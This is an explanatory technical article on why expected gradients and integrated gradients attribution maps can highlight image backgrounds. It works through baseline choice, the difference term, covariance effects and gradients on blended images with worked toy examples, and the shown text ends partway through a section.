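# Why expected gradients can highlight the background of an image instead of the object

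## How expected gradients assigns importance to pixels

Expected gradients (EG) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. The classifier, usually a neural network, takes in the colour values of an image and outputs a score for each possible label, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". EG divides one of these scores among the pixels. Each pixel gets a number, its attribution, which is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if the pixel lowered it. These numbers, shown at their pixel positions, form an attribution map, which researchers use to check whether the classifier relies on the object that the label names. Sometimes the map highlights the sky, the grass or a wall behind the object instead, and it is not obvious whether the classifier or the method is responsible.

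*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows attribution maps for four validation images from ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. The maps are for Inception V4, a network that classifies over 80% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. It classified all four images correctly and with high confidence, but the goldfinch map highlights the green background, and the killer whale map leaves the black parts of the whale dark. The maps use integrated gradients (IG), the older method from which EG derives, rather than EG itself. They also show absolute values, so a bright patch of green might have lowered the goldfinch score rather than raised it.

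The green may appear because the network really does treat greenery as evidence for goldfinches. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show a map of a cabbage butterfly that also marks the leaf, and they note that an object's context may contribute to the prediction. But the green might also come from the arithmetic of the method, or from how the network behaves on the artificial images that the method feeds into it. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated artefacts of altering the image from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. So it helps to know exactly which quantities EG multiplies and averages.

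### From the class score to integrated gradients

EG divides up the class score, which can be either a logit or a probability. A logit is the raw number a network computes for each class, and a function called softmax converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, allow either, while Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit. The choice can matter for backgrounds because the probability of "goldfinch" also depends on the logits of all the other classes. If some green pixels only lower the logit for "seagull", they still raise the probability of "goldfinch", so they would get credit in a map of that probability but not in a map of the goldfinch logit.

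The gradient with respect to a pixel is the slope of the score, or how much the score changes per unit of change in that pixel when the change is very small and all other pixels stay the same. Strictly, a colour pixel has three values and therefore three slopes. In a linear model, the slope is the pixel's coefficient, which is the same for every image. In a deep network, the slope varies from image to image and is often close to zero at the image being explained.

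This last problem goes by the name of saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and after that it is flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, although the variable is responsible for the entire output. Large networks show the same pattern. When Sturmfels and colleagues faded an image in gradually and plotted the score for the correct class, the score shot up early and then levelled off, and by the time the image was complete it hardly moved. Someone who measured the slope only at the complete image would find that small changes to the bird do very little, which is true but not much of an explanation.

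IG gets round this by measuring the slope all the way along. It starts from a second image, the baseline, which stands for missing information and is often plain black, and moves in a straight line from there to the image under study:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the class score, $x$ is the explained image as a list of pixel values, $x_i$ is the $i$-th value in that list, and $x'$ is the baseline, with values $x'_i$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the blended image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ changes from the baseline to the input. The blend is a darkened copy of the photograph if the baseline is black, and looks like a double exposure if the baseline is another photograph. The fraction with the curly $\partial$ is the slope of the score with respect to pixel value $i$ at that blend,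 and the integral averages this slope over the whole path from baseline to input.

The formula multiplies two factors, the difference term $x_i - x'_i$ and the gradient term, which is the averaged slope. The difference term comes from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, pixel value $i$ changes at the rate $x_i - x'_i$, and multiplying this rate by the slope gives the pixel value's contribution to the change in the score. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full change in the output.

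On a computer the integral becomes a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5%.

### From one baseline to the whole training set

An IG map depends on the choice of baseline $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, and for object recognition they recommended a black image. They did not think a near-zero score was enough, because a tiny perturbation can reduce the "elephant" score of a microscope photograph to zero, and a map computed from that baseline might contain artefacts of the altered photograph.

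The trouble is that a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even where those pixels make up a killer whale. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced EG partly to avoid having to pick a single baseline. EG is the average of IG over many baselines, which come from a baseline distribution $D$, by default the training set with every image equally likely:

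$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\, p_D(x')\, dx' = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

The density $p_D(x')$ gives the weight of each baseline, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws, and $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The step from the middle expression to the last one works because an integral from 0 to 1 is the same thing as an average over a uniformly random $\alpha$. Two nested averages collapse into one. (A warning for anyone who checks this against the 2021 journal version by Erion and colleagues: the formula for IG in its main text lacks the difference term, though the formula for EG has it.)

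In this form, EG is easy to estimate:

1. Draw an image $x'$ at random from the training set.
2. Draw a number $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Form the blended image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$.
4. Compute the gradient of the class score at the blended image. This gives a slope for every pixel value at once.
5. Multiply each slope by the difference $x_i - x'_i$.
6. Repeat with fresh draws and average the results, pixel by pixel.

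The other reason for EG was that this method takes little computation. Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions while a network was still learning, by adding a penalty to the training objective (an "attribution prior") that grows when, for instance, neighbouring pixels get very different attributions. IG would have needed hundreds of extra gradient computations at every training step, and earlier work they cite found that training with IG can take up to 30 times as long as usual. With EG, one draw per image at each step was enough because the errors even out over thousands of steps. A map of a single image needs far more draws because there are no training steps over which its errors can even out.

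According to the journal version, when $D$ is the training set, EG identifies the features that make an image's output differ, on average, from the outputs at the other points in the dataset. For a photograph of a goldfinch, EG therefore shows roughly what gives it a higher goldfinch score than a typical ImageNet photograph, which is different from showing where the bird is. The bird presumably accounts for much of the difference, but the greenery could contribute too, since a typical ImageNet photograph may show a trombone or a fireboat and have no greenery in it. A different $D$ changes the comparison. Erion and colleagues mention comparing a handwritten seven only with ones, to see why it is a seven *rather than a one*, or comparing an 80-year-old patient only with other 80-year-olds, so that age does not trivially come out as the main risk factor.

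Each training photograph is full of signal, so it also fails Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that a single baseline contain none. Only the distribution as a whole can represent not knowing a pixel's value. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on another variant of IG, describes averaging as a way to rely less on any one baseline and get more stable results. That seems fair, but the results still depend on which baselines are averaged.

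A toy example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Let the score be $f = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1, 1)$. Against the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives each variable 1/2. Against the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1. Both answers are correct relative to their baselines. Suppose $x_1$ is a pixel on the bird, $x_2$ is a pixel in the greenery, and EG draws each baseline half of the time. EG then gives the bird pixel 1/4 and the green pixel 3/4. The score depends equally on both pixels, and the green one gets more only because the second baseline already sets the bird pixel to its value in the input.

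Both versions of Erion and colleagues' paper note that attribution maps tend to highlight "seemingly unimportant background pixels". They took this as a hint that the model might be vulnerable to adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that mislead a classifier), so they trained a model to have smoother attributions. Wang and colleagues report that some researchers who study IG and related methods think instead that noise on irrelevant features comes mainly from the design of the methods, not from the model.

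### Two meanings of "background", and the names of the software

The journal version by Erion and colleagues also uses the phrase "background reference" to mean the baseline, not the part of the image behind the object. SHAP, a Python library named after Shapley values (a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players), uses "background" in the same way. To compute EG with SHAP, the user has to supply a "background dataset", which is the set of reference images.

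The two meanings of "background" are easy to confuse because both concern images and both affect the same map. If the background dataset contains a close-up of a trombone, every pixel of that close-up is used in the calculation, including the trombone. The greenery behind the goldfinch is background in the ordinary sense whether or not any reference image contains greenery. The simplest way to avoid this confusion is to use "background" only for the pixels of the explained image that lie outside the labelled object, and to call the reference images baselines.

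EG has several names. In SHAP it is `GradientExplainer`, which uses 200 random samples per explanation by default. Captum, a PyTorch library, has a `GradientShap` class that picks a random baseline and a random point on the path, as in the recipe above, and can also add random noise to the input. Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* describes it as an approximation of SHAP values based on expected gradients. The *Expected Gradients* page for the R package innsight lists "GradSHAP" as another name for EG.

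Captum's GradientSHAP takes five samples by default, and if the user passes no baselines, it uses zeros. With these defaults, it gives a rough estimate of IG with one constant baseline. That baseline may not be black, because many image pipelines shift pixel values so that zero corresponds to an average colour. Two people who both report GradientSHAP maps may therefore have computed quite different quantities, so it helps to check whether a map used the defaults before interpreting it.

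### What the formula guarantees

The case for IG and EG rests largely on axioms, which are properties that one can prove from the formula without looking at any particular network. Two of these axioms are relevant to backgrounds.

Completeness concerns the total. For a single baseline, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the score of the input minus the score of the baseline. This follows from the chain rule: add up every pixel's part in the change of the score, at every point of the path, and the result is the whole change. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, state the version for a distribution of baselines:

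$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big]$$

Suppose that the goldfinch photograph has a logit of 12 and that the average goldfinch logit over the training set is 1. The attributions then add up to 11. They are therefore measured in logits, and their sum can be used to check the calculation. If the sum is far from 11, the estimate needs more samples. But the total doesn't determine how the 11 is divided between the bird and the greenery. The bird could get 10 and the greenery 1, or the other way round, or the bird could get 30 and the greenery −19. Errors of opposite sign also cancel in the sum, so a map can have the right total and still be wrong at individual pixels.

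If the score does not depend on a pixel in any image, that pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero. This is the dummy property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b). It holds because the slope with respect to such a pixel is zero everywhere, so every term in the average is zero, regardless of the baseline or the number of samples. Lundstrom and colleagues confirm that the property carries over from one baseline to a distribution of baselines.

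Turned around, this says that EG never credits a pixel that the model ignores everywhere. If the greenery has a nonzero attribution, then there is some image, somewhere among the blends, on which the goldfinch score reacts to those pixels. A background highlight is therefore never made up out of nothing. (The reverse does not hold. A pixel can matter to the classifier and still get zero, like the black pixels of the killer whale.)

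The dummy property is probably less reassuring than it seems. It applies only to pixels that have no effect on the score for any input, and a trained classifier has hardly any of these because nearly every pixel feeds into the score by some route. The property therefore excludes very little in practice. The axioms together also don't determine how credit must be divided among the pixels. The original paper on IG stated that only path methods (methods that add up gradients along some path from baseline to input) satisfy a certain set of axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the proof relied on a theorem about functions that never decrease, which does not apply to neural networks, and that the claim was false as stated. They repaired it by adding an axiom, but even the repaired version allows many different paths. Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that such axioms may be necessary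 for a good explanation but not sufficient for a useful one.

There is also the matter of *which* images the dependence shows up on. EG computes practically all of its gradients on blends, since a random $\alpha$ has no real chance of being exactly 0 or 1, and Sturmfels and colleagues concede that such blends generally do not belong to the distribution the network learned from. A made-up score with two pixels shows what can happen:

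$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 (1 - x_1)\, x_2$$

Suppose $x_1$ is a pixel in the bird and $x_2$ is a pixel in the greenery, and that each is either 0 or 1 in real photographs. Then $x_1(1 - x_1)$ is zero in every real photograph, so switching the green pixel between 0 and 1 never changes the score. In a blend, however, $x_1$ can be 0.5, and the green pixel then affects the score. For the input $(1, 1)$, with the four possible photographs as equally likely baselines, EG gives the bird pixel 11/24 and the green pixel 1/24. These add up to 1/2, as completeness requires, but a twelfth of that total goes to a pixel that doesn't affect the score of any real photograph.

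## The difference term: how the baseline decides which pixels can receive credit

The green pixel in the last example got its credit through the gradient term, because the score reacted to it only on blended images. The difference term can put credit on the background more simply, even in a model whose gradients are the same for every image. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls this factor the "Delta". Wherever it is zero, the attribution is zero, however strongly the network responds to the pixel. The choice of baseline therefore determines, before the classifier is run, which pixels cannot receive credit.

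### Pixels that match the baseline

This is why the killer whale's black skin stays dark in the map. When IG starts from a black image, the white patches and the water brighten from blend to blend, but the skin stays black, so there is no change to credit. The skin gets zero credit even if the network relies on it, because starting from black doesn't remove black skin.

Completeness fixes the total attribution, so if the skin gets none, all of it goes to the other pixels, some of which belong to the water.

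An interactive figure in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same thing for other colours. The reader selects part of a segmented image, and its colour becomes the baseline. Pixels of that colour then receive no credit, even if they are part of the main object. Choosing green as the baseline would therefore remove the green behind a goldfinch from the map, without showing whether the network uses greenery.

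In the worst case, the object matches the baseline and the background doesn't. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a black beetle in bright surroundings. IG from a black baseline gives no credit to the centre of the beetle and highlights bright background pixels.

A pixel can lose credit without matching the baseline exactly. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that any constant baseline tends to overrate pixels far from it and underrate pixels close to it. With a black baseline and the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at 250 gets 50 times as much credit as a pixel at 5 for the same slope. Bright backgrounds such as snow, overcast skies and white walls therefore get extra credit.

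The difference term can also make edges in the photograph appear in the map. With a black baseline, the difference term is just the pixel value, and *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses maps that multiply slopes by pixel values. These maps look sharper than the slopes alone, but a black-and-white edge in the picture can appear in the map even if the slopes have no edge there. For example, a picket fence behind a dog may look crisp in the map just because it is crisp in the photo. *SmoothGrad* also argues for multiplying, on the grounds that in a linear model with weights $w_i$, it makes sense to call $w_i x_i$ the contribution of $x_i$ to the score. The product is fine as long as zero is the right baseline.

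Integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, which is right if black means "nothing here". Sturmfels and colleagues accept that this is part of what a baseline is for, but they describe a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. A model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous would rate this patient as high-risk, yet IG with an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no importance. Black in a photograph is ambiguous in the same way. It may well be missing information in an unlit corner, but on a whale it is part of the object, and IG with a black baseline gives it no credit in either case.

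With a baseline of zeros, the colour that gets no credit also depends on how the image pipeline shifts pixel values. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports that shifting all the inputs changes maps made with a zero-vector baseline but not maps made with a black image as the baseline.

The same rule can also be used to keep credit off irrelevant pixels. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that if the baseline differs from the input only at the pixels that carry the evidence, those pixels receive all the credit.

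### A dark bird on a white sky, and on a black one

Two pixels are enough to show how far the choice of baseline can move the credit. Let $o$ be the brightness of a pixel on the object and $b$ the brightness of a pixel in the background, both running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the score be

$$f(o, b) = 4(1 - o) + b.$$

This classifier detects a dark bird. Its slopes are $-4$ for the object pixel (the bird) and $1$ for the background pixel (the sky) in every image. So changing the bird pixel affects the output four times as much as changing the sky pixel by the same amount.

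The first photograph shows a black bird on a white sky, so $o = 0$, $b = 1$ and the score is 5. IG from a black baseline gives the bird $(0 - 0) \times (-4) = 0$ and the sky $(1 - 0) \times 1 = 1$, so all the credit goes to the background. The sum is correct, because a black image scores 4 and $5 - 4 = 1$.

EG replaces the black image with many baselines. Suppose their average brightness is 0.5 at both pixels. Only this average matters here, because the slopes are constant. The bird now gets $(0 - 0.5) \times (-4) = 2$ and the sky gets $(1 - 0.5) \times 1 = 0.5$, so the bird's share of the total rises from zero to four fifths.

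If the same bird is against a black sky, $o = 0$ and $b = 0$. IG from black gives both the bird and the sky 0 because the photograph and the baseline are the same image. EG gives the bird 2 again, but it gives the sky $(0 - 0.5) \times 1 = -0.5$.

| Baseline | Black bird | White sky | Black bird | Black sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Average brightness 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

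The 2 for the bird and the −0.5 for the black sky come from the same subtraction. A black baseline automatically gives every black pixel zero, which is wrong for the bird but convenient for the sky. EG removes this automatic zero for both, so night skies and dark studio backdrops, which never show up in a black-baseline map, can show up in an EG map. The −0.5 is also reasonable, because this classifier prefers bright skies and the black one lowered the photograph's score by half a point relative to the average. But in a map that shows only absolute values, the black sky is exactly as bright as the white one.

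The black baseline scores 4 here, far from the near-zero score that Sundararajan and colleagues ask for, so one could object to using it. But they report that black images do meet this requirement for image networks, and the whale's skin still gets zero credit.

Kapishnikov and colleagues deal with the beetle by using a black and a white baseline together. Any pixel's distances from black and white add up to 1, so in their view every pixel has an equal chance of receiving credit. Their argument is about the sizes of the differences, but the differences also have signs. A mid-grey pixel lies 0.5 above black and 0.5 below white, so with a constant slope its two attributions cancel, and mid-grey pixels are now the ones that receive no credit. In the example, averaging the rows for black and white gives the same numbers as the row for 0.5.

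### What averaging over baselines rewards

In a linear model, EG depends only on the average baseline. A deep network is not linear, and the gradient term can differ from one baseline to the next. One line of algebra separates the two effects. Let $G_i$ be the gradient term of pixel $i$ on the path from a particular baseline, and let $\mu_i$ be the mean of $x'_i$ over the baseline distribution. The definition by Erion and colleagues then reads $\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}[(x_i - x'_i)\,G_i]$. Write the difference as $(x_i - \mu_i) - (x'_i - \mu_i)$ and average each piece:

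$$\mathrm{EG}_i = (x_i - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[G_i] \;-\; \mathrm{Cov}(x'_i, G_i).$$

The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(x'_i, G_i)$ is positive if baselines that are brighter than average at pixel $i$ tend to have a larger gradient term there.

The product $(x_i - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$ gives a pixel credit for being brighter or darker than training images usually are *at that position*, provided that the network responds to it. If most photographs in the training set are pale at the top and dark at the bottom, a pale sky gets little of this credit and a dark sky gets more. The mean of a large and varied collection is presumably close to grey everywhere, so white, black and strongly coloured backgrounds would get the most.

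Conversely, common features get little credit, even when the model depends on them. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a toy hiring model for a moving company, which recommends only applicants who are male and good at lifting. The two conditions count equally, but in their made-up population 90% of applicants are male and only half lift well. With references from this population, a method based on Shapley values gives 0.05 to "male" and 0.45 to "good lifter" when it explains the score of an applicant who is both. (EG gives the same two numbers if one writes the rule as a product.) By the same reasoning, if nearly all the baselines contained a bird, EG would give the bird in the photograph hardly any credit, and more would go to its surroundings.

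The covariance can put credit on a background that is exactly average. Suppose the score is $o \times b$, where $o$ is now 1 if a bird is present and 0 if not, and $b$ measures how green the surroundings are, so greenery counts only if there is a bird. Half of the baselines show a bird in full greenery, $(1, 1)$, and half show neither, $(0, 0)$. The photograph has a bird and exactly the average amount of green, $(1, 0.5)$.

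- From the baseline without a bird, the green pixel has a difference of 0.5 and an average slope of 0.5, so it gets 1/4.
- From the baseline with a bird, it has a difference of −0.5 and a slope of 1, so it gets −1/2.

The green pixel's average is −1/8, and the bird gets +1/8. The green pixel is exactly as green as the mean, so its brightness product is zero and the entire −1/8 comes from the covariance. The covariance arises because the baselines with more green also contain a bird, and the score responds more strongly to green when a bird is there. In a map of absolute values, the green pixel would be as bright as the bird.

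Storing each baseline pixel with its slope makes it possible to estimate both parts from the same random draws used for EG. If a background highlight comes mostly from $(x_i - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$, the next question is what is unusual about that patch. If it comes mostly from the covariance, the patch's colour may have little to do with it, and it is more useful to check which baselines give large slopes there.

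### Credit for something that is not in the picture

So far the background at least contained something, even if it was only a bright sky. EG can also highlight a corner because it is empty. Let the score be

$$f = c - d,$$

where $c$ is evidence for the class and $d$ is evidence for a rival class in one corner of the image, say a seagull in the corner of a goldfinch photograph. The explained image has a clear goldfinch and an empty corner, so $c = 1$ and $d = 0$. The baselines have $c = 0.1$ and $d = 0.5$ on average.

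EG gives the goldfinch $(1 - 0.1) \times 1 = 0.9$ and the corner $(0 - 0.5) \times (-1) = 0.5$. These add up to 1.4, which is the image's score (1) minus the average baseline score (−0.4). About 36% of the credit goes to an empty corner, and because this credit is positive, it looks just like evidence for a goldfinch. With a baseline in which both $c$ and $d$ are zero, the corner would have received no credit.

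The arithmetic is correct. The photograph scores higher than the average baseline partly because it contains no seagull to lower its score. It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. An average of 0.5 for the rival is high, and with an average of 0.05 the corner would get only about 5% of the total. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so any one rival species will rarely appear in a given corner. People, furniture and other things that count against many animal classes are presumably much more common.

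Merrick and Taly found an extreme version of this in real data. Their model uses five features to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and they wanted to explain a surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person. This person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the dataset. When they drew each feature of their references uniformly from its whole range, nearly every reference had capital gains, and the average prediction for the references was 0.82. Capital gains then got an attribution of −0.79, and no other feature got more than 0.04 in either direction, so the explanation was almost entirely the person's lack of capital gains. With references drawn from the dataset, capital gains got only −0.03 for the same person and model.

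### "Compared to what?"

Sarpong and Commey sum up the choice of reference in the question "Compared to what?" Merrick and Taly base their whole account of attribution on it. They draw on psychology research, according to which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If a program gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, and the helpful comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with every essay submitted. On this view, the reference distribution is part of the question, so the person who wants the explanation should choose it deliberately.

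Merrick and Taly work with Shapley values, which swap features between input and reference instead of blending the two images. But they prove that the attributions for a distribution of references are the average of the attributions for single references, and EG averages IG maps in the same way. So their interpretation seems to carry over, and an EG map with training-set baselines would explain why the image got this score rather than the average score of the training images.

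"The average training image's score" means the average of many scores, not the score of an averaged image. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) warns that there may be no possible input with that average output. The same paper says Merrick and Taly ask a slightly different question, which is why the input got its score rather than the score of a reference $r$ from the distribution. That version is easier to picture, since EG compares the goldfinch photograph with one real training image after another, each with different things in its corners, and averages the results.

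Someone who looks at a map of a goldfinch usually wants to know where in this picture the network found the bird. I suspect this explains much of the puzzlement over highlighted backgrounds, since an empty corner seems a strange answer to that question even though it correctly answers the one about the average training image.

Attributions can change a lot with the choice of baseline. Merrick and Taly explain why a loan model gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each got an attribution of 0.00. Compared only with accepted applications, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have thought these features irrelevant to the rejection.

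*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) allows any image as a baseline, depending on the user's needs, because the attribution always concerns the difference between input and baseline. The paper rejects the rule that a baseline should score near zero, partly because the rule breaks down for object detectors, which output the coordinates of a box. It still describes an all-zero image as the closest to how people and models perceive images. Sundararajan and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the map to show properties of the input only. For EG, the paper's view seems more convincing, because the map will always reflect what the baselines contain.

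Averaging over comparisons can also hide a feature's influence. In a model of hourly bike rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, even though it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its large positive and negative values had cancelled out. A background that looks dark in an EG map may likewise have mattered in most of the comparisons that were averaged.

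### Which backgrounds each baseline leaves out

Researchers now use a wide range of baselines. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve, including scrambled versions of the input. The choice can matter a lot. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), replacing an all-zero baseline with a blurred one raises IG's score on one measure of map quality from 0.16 to 0.30. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) classifies baselines partly by whether they are static (the same for every input) or dynamic (different from input to input). This distinction is useful for backgrounds because a static baseline image has the same blind spot for every photograph, whereas a dynamic baseline's blind spot depends on the photograph.

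A black baseline leaves out night skies, deep shadows and black backdrops, and gives the most weight to snow, white walls and overcast skies. Sundararajan and colleagues accepted noise as an alternative but thought black might give cleaner pictures of edges. Any other constant colour has the same problem with different backgrounds, so a grey baseline would leave out a grey road.

A **blurred baseline** is a blurred copy of the photograph. A pixel that looks like its neighbours barely changes under blurring, so a clear sky, a plain wall or an out-of-focus lawn gets almost no credit. Leaves, gravel and branches do change, so they can get credit. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a bias towards fine detail, or high-frequency information. The smooth inside of a large object loses credit along with the smooth sky, so the killer whale's flank may get no more credit than before. Blurring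 also smears a dark bird into the white sky around it, which makes the baseline darker than the photograph in a band around the bird. The sky can get credit only within that band. Haug and colleagues add that a strong enough blur approaches a constant baseline, which brings back the bias of constant colours.

A uniform noise baseline gives each pixel a random value from the whole valid range. In a single draw, some of these values happen to land close to the photograph's, and those pixels lose their credit. Sturmfels and colleagues list this as a source of artefacts. Averaging over many draws removes the speckle, but pixels with extreme values still tend to get more credit. The noise averages to mid-grey, so black and white backgrounds earn credit for unusual brightness, while mid-grey ones don't. Even ignoring signs, a black or white pixel is on average 0.5 away from a uniformly random value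 on a 0-to-1 scale, and a mid-grey pixel only 0.25.

A **Gaussian noise** baseline is the photograph plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Its mean at every pixel is the photograph's own value, so $x_i - \mu_i$ is zero everywhere and only the covariance remains. No colour has an advantage, which is roughly what Deng and colleagues want. They call a baseline unbiased if the difference terms of different pixels are similar, and suggest averaging over small random differences with a mean of zero. But in the linear bird model the covariance is also zero, so the bird and the sky both receive no credit. The map then shows only how the network departs from linear behaviour near the photograph, which is quite far from what most people want to know.

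The symmetry isn't perfect either, because pixel values have limits. Sturmfels and colleagues cut the noise off at the ends of the valid range, so it can only raise a black pixel and only lower a white one. Suppose this shifts the mean by $m$ in each case. The black bird then gets $4m$ and the white sky gets $m$, the same four-to-one split as in EG with a mean of 0.5. A light grey sky far enough from the limit still gets nothing. As the noise gets stronger, this baseline approaches uniform noise.

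**Training images** are the default baselines for EG and have the weakest blind spot. A white corner gets zero credit from every baseline that is also white there, but other baselines are dark or green there, so the average is rarely exactly zero. Nearly every background pixel that the network responds to can therefore receive some credit. A pixel gets the least if it looks typical for its position and the covariance is small. It gets more if it is unusually bright, dark or colourful, or if it lacks something that training images often have there and that counts against the class.

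The baseline's class also matters. The training set contains other goldfinches, and comparing two goldfinch photographs shows little about which features distinguish a goldfinch from other classes. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned tissue slides, raises this problem for baselines drawn from the dataset and takes them from the opposite class instead. When both images show goldfinches, the birds partly cancel, and much of the remaining difference may lie in the background. This affects only about one baseline in a thousand when there are 1,000 classes of similar size, but about half when there are two.

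The automatic zero can also return for pixels that barely vary across the training set. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on black, the corners are black in almost every image. EG therefore gives those corners no credit, just as IG with a black baseline does, even if the network would react strongly to a white dot there.

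## The gradient term: what the network responds to on blended images

If a pixel differs from the baseline, its credit depends on the gradient term. EG computes this term on blended images, so background pixels can get credit because of how the network responds to images that no camera would produce.

### From a fireboat to a goldfinch

Suppose EG explains a photograph of a goldfinch in front of greenery and draws a photograph of a fireboat as the baseline. Say the boat's white hull stands out from the dark water by 200 brightness levels (out of 255), and the bird stands out from the leaves by 150. Blending scales both contrasts:

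| Share of the goldfinch photograph | Contrast of the hull | Contrast of the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 15 |
| 50% | 100 | 75 |
| 90% | 20 | 135 |

When the blend is 10% goldfinch, the network receives a slightly hazy picture of a fireboat. The gradient of the goldfinch score shows which small changes to this picture would raise the score, and its largest values may well lie along the hull. The attribution map puts these values at the same positions in the goldfinch photograph, where there may be only leaves.

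At 50%, the picture is a double exposure. The outline of the hull crosses the greenery and twigs, producing corners and textures that neither photograph contains, and the network may respond to these as well. At 90%, the boat is only faintly visible in the goldfinch photograph, and the slopes should mostly reflect the bird and its real surroundings.

EG gives all these blends equal weight. The difference term doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so a slope measured on a mostly fireboat blend counts as much as an equally large slope measured on a mostly goldfinch blend. In half of the draws, the fireboat makes up more of the picture than the goldfinch does.

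Other baselines have edges in different places, so the outline of any particular boat blurs when EG averages over baselines. The leaves can still keep some credit because of the covariance described in the previous section.

The choice between logit and probability affects which blends matter most. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) show in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the main term in the gradient of a softmax probability is the gradient of the class's own logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the class. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$, and the terms for the other classes also shrink at both extremes. A map of the probability therefore mostly reflects blends on which the network is undecided. With a fireboat as the baseline, these are presumably the double exposures somewhere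 in the middle. A map of the logit has no such factor, so blends that show a hazy fireboat count in full.

In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) blended random pairs of training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often a network predicted a class that belonged to neither image. A network trained the usual way made this mistake more often than one trained with mixup, and its gradients on the blends were larger. Mixup trains the network on blended images with correspondingly blended labels, so that its output changes more evenly between one image and another.

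The blended images in this test have the same form as EG's, so there is good reason to distrust some of the gradients that EG collects from an ordinary network. There is less reason to distrust those from a network trained with mixup, though this depends on the mixup settings. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues drew the mixing proportion uniformly between 0 and 1, as EG does. On ImageNet, they used settings that make most blends resemble one of the two photographs, so those networks were trained on fewer images in which both photographs are clearly visible.

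Realistic baselines don't solve the problem, because a blend of two realistic images can be unrealistic. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly notes that a straight path between two physically possible states may pass through states with no physical meaning, where the model's sensitivities may be unrealistic.

### Evidence that the network has twice

Strange pictures aren't the only way for the gradient term to put credit on a background. It can also happen when the network behaves sensibly on every blend. Let $o$ be the evidence for the class from the object (the bird), let $b$ be the evidence from the background (the greenery), and let the score be

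$$f(o, b) = \min(1,\ o + b).$$

The score rises with the total evidence until it reaches a ceiling of 1. In the photograph, $o = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so the total evidence is more than enough to reach the ceiling. Deleting the greenery therefore leaves the score at 1, while deleting the bird lowers it to 0.5.

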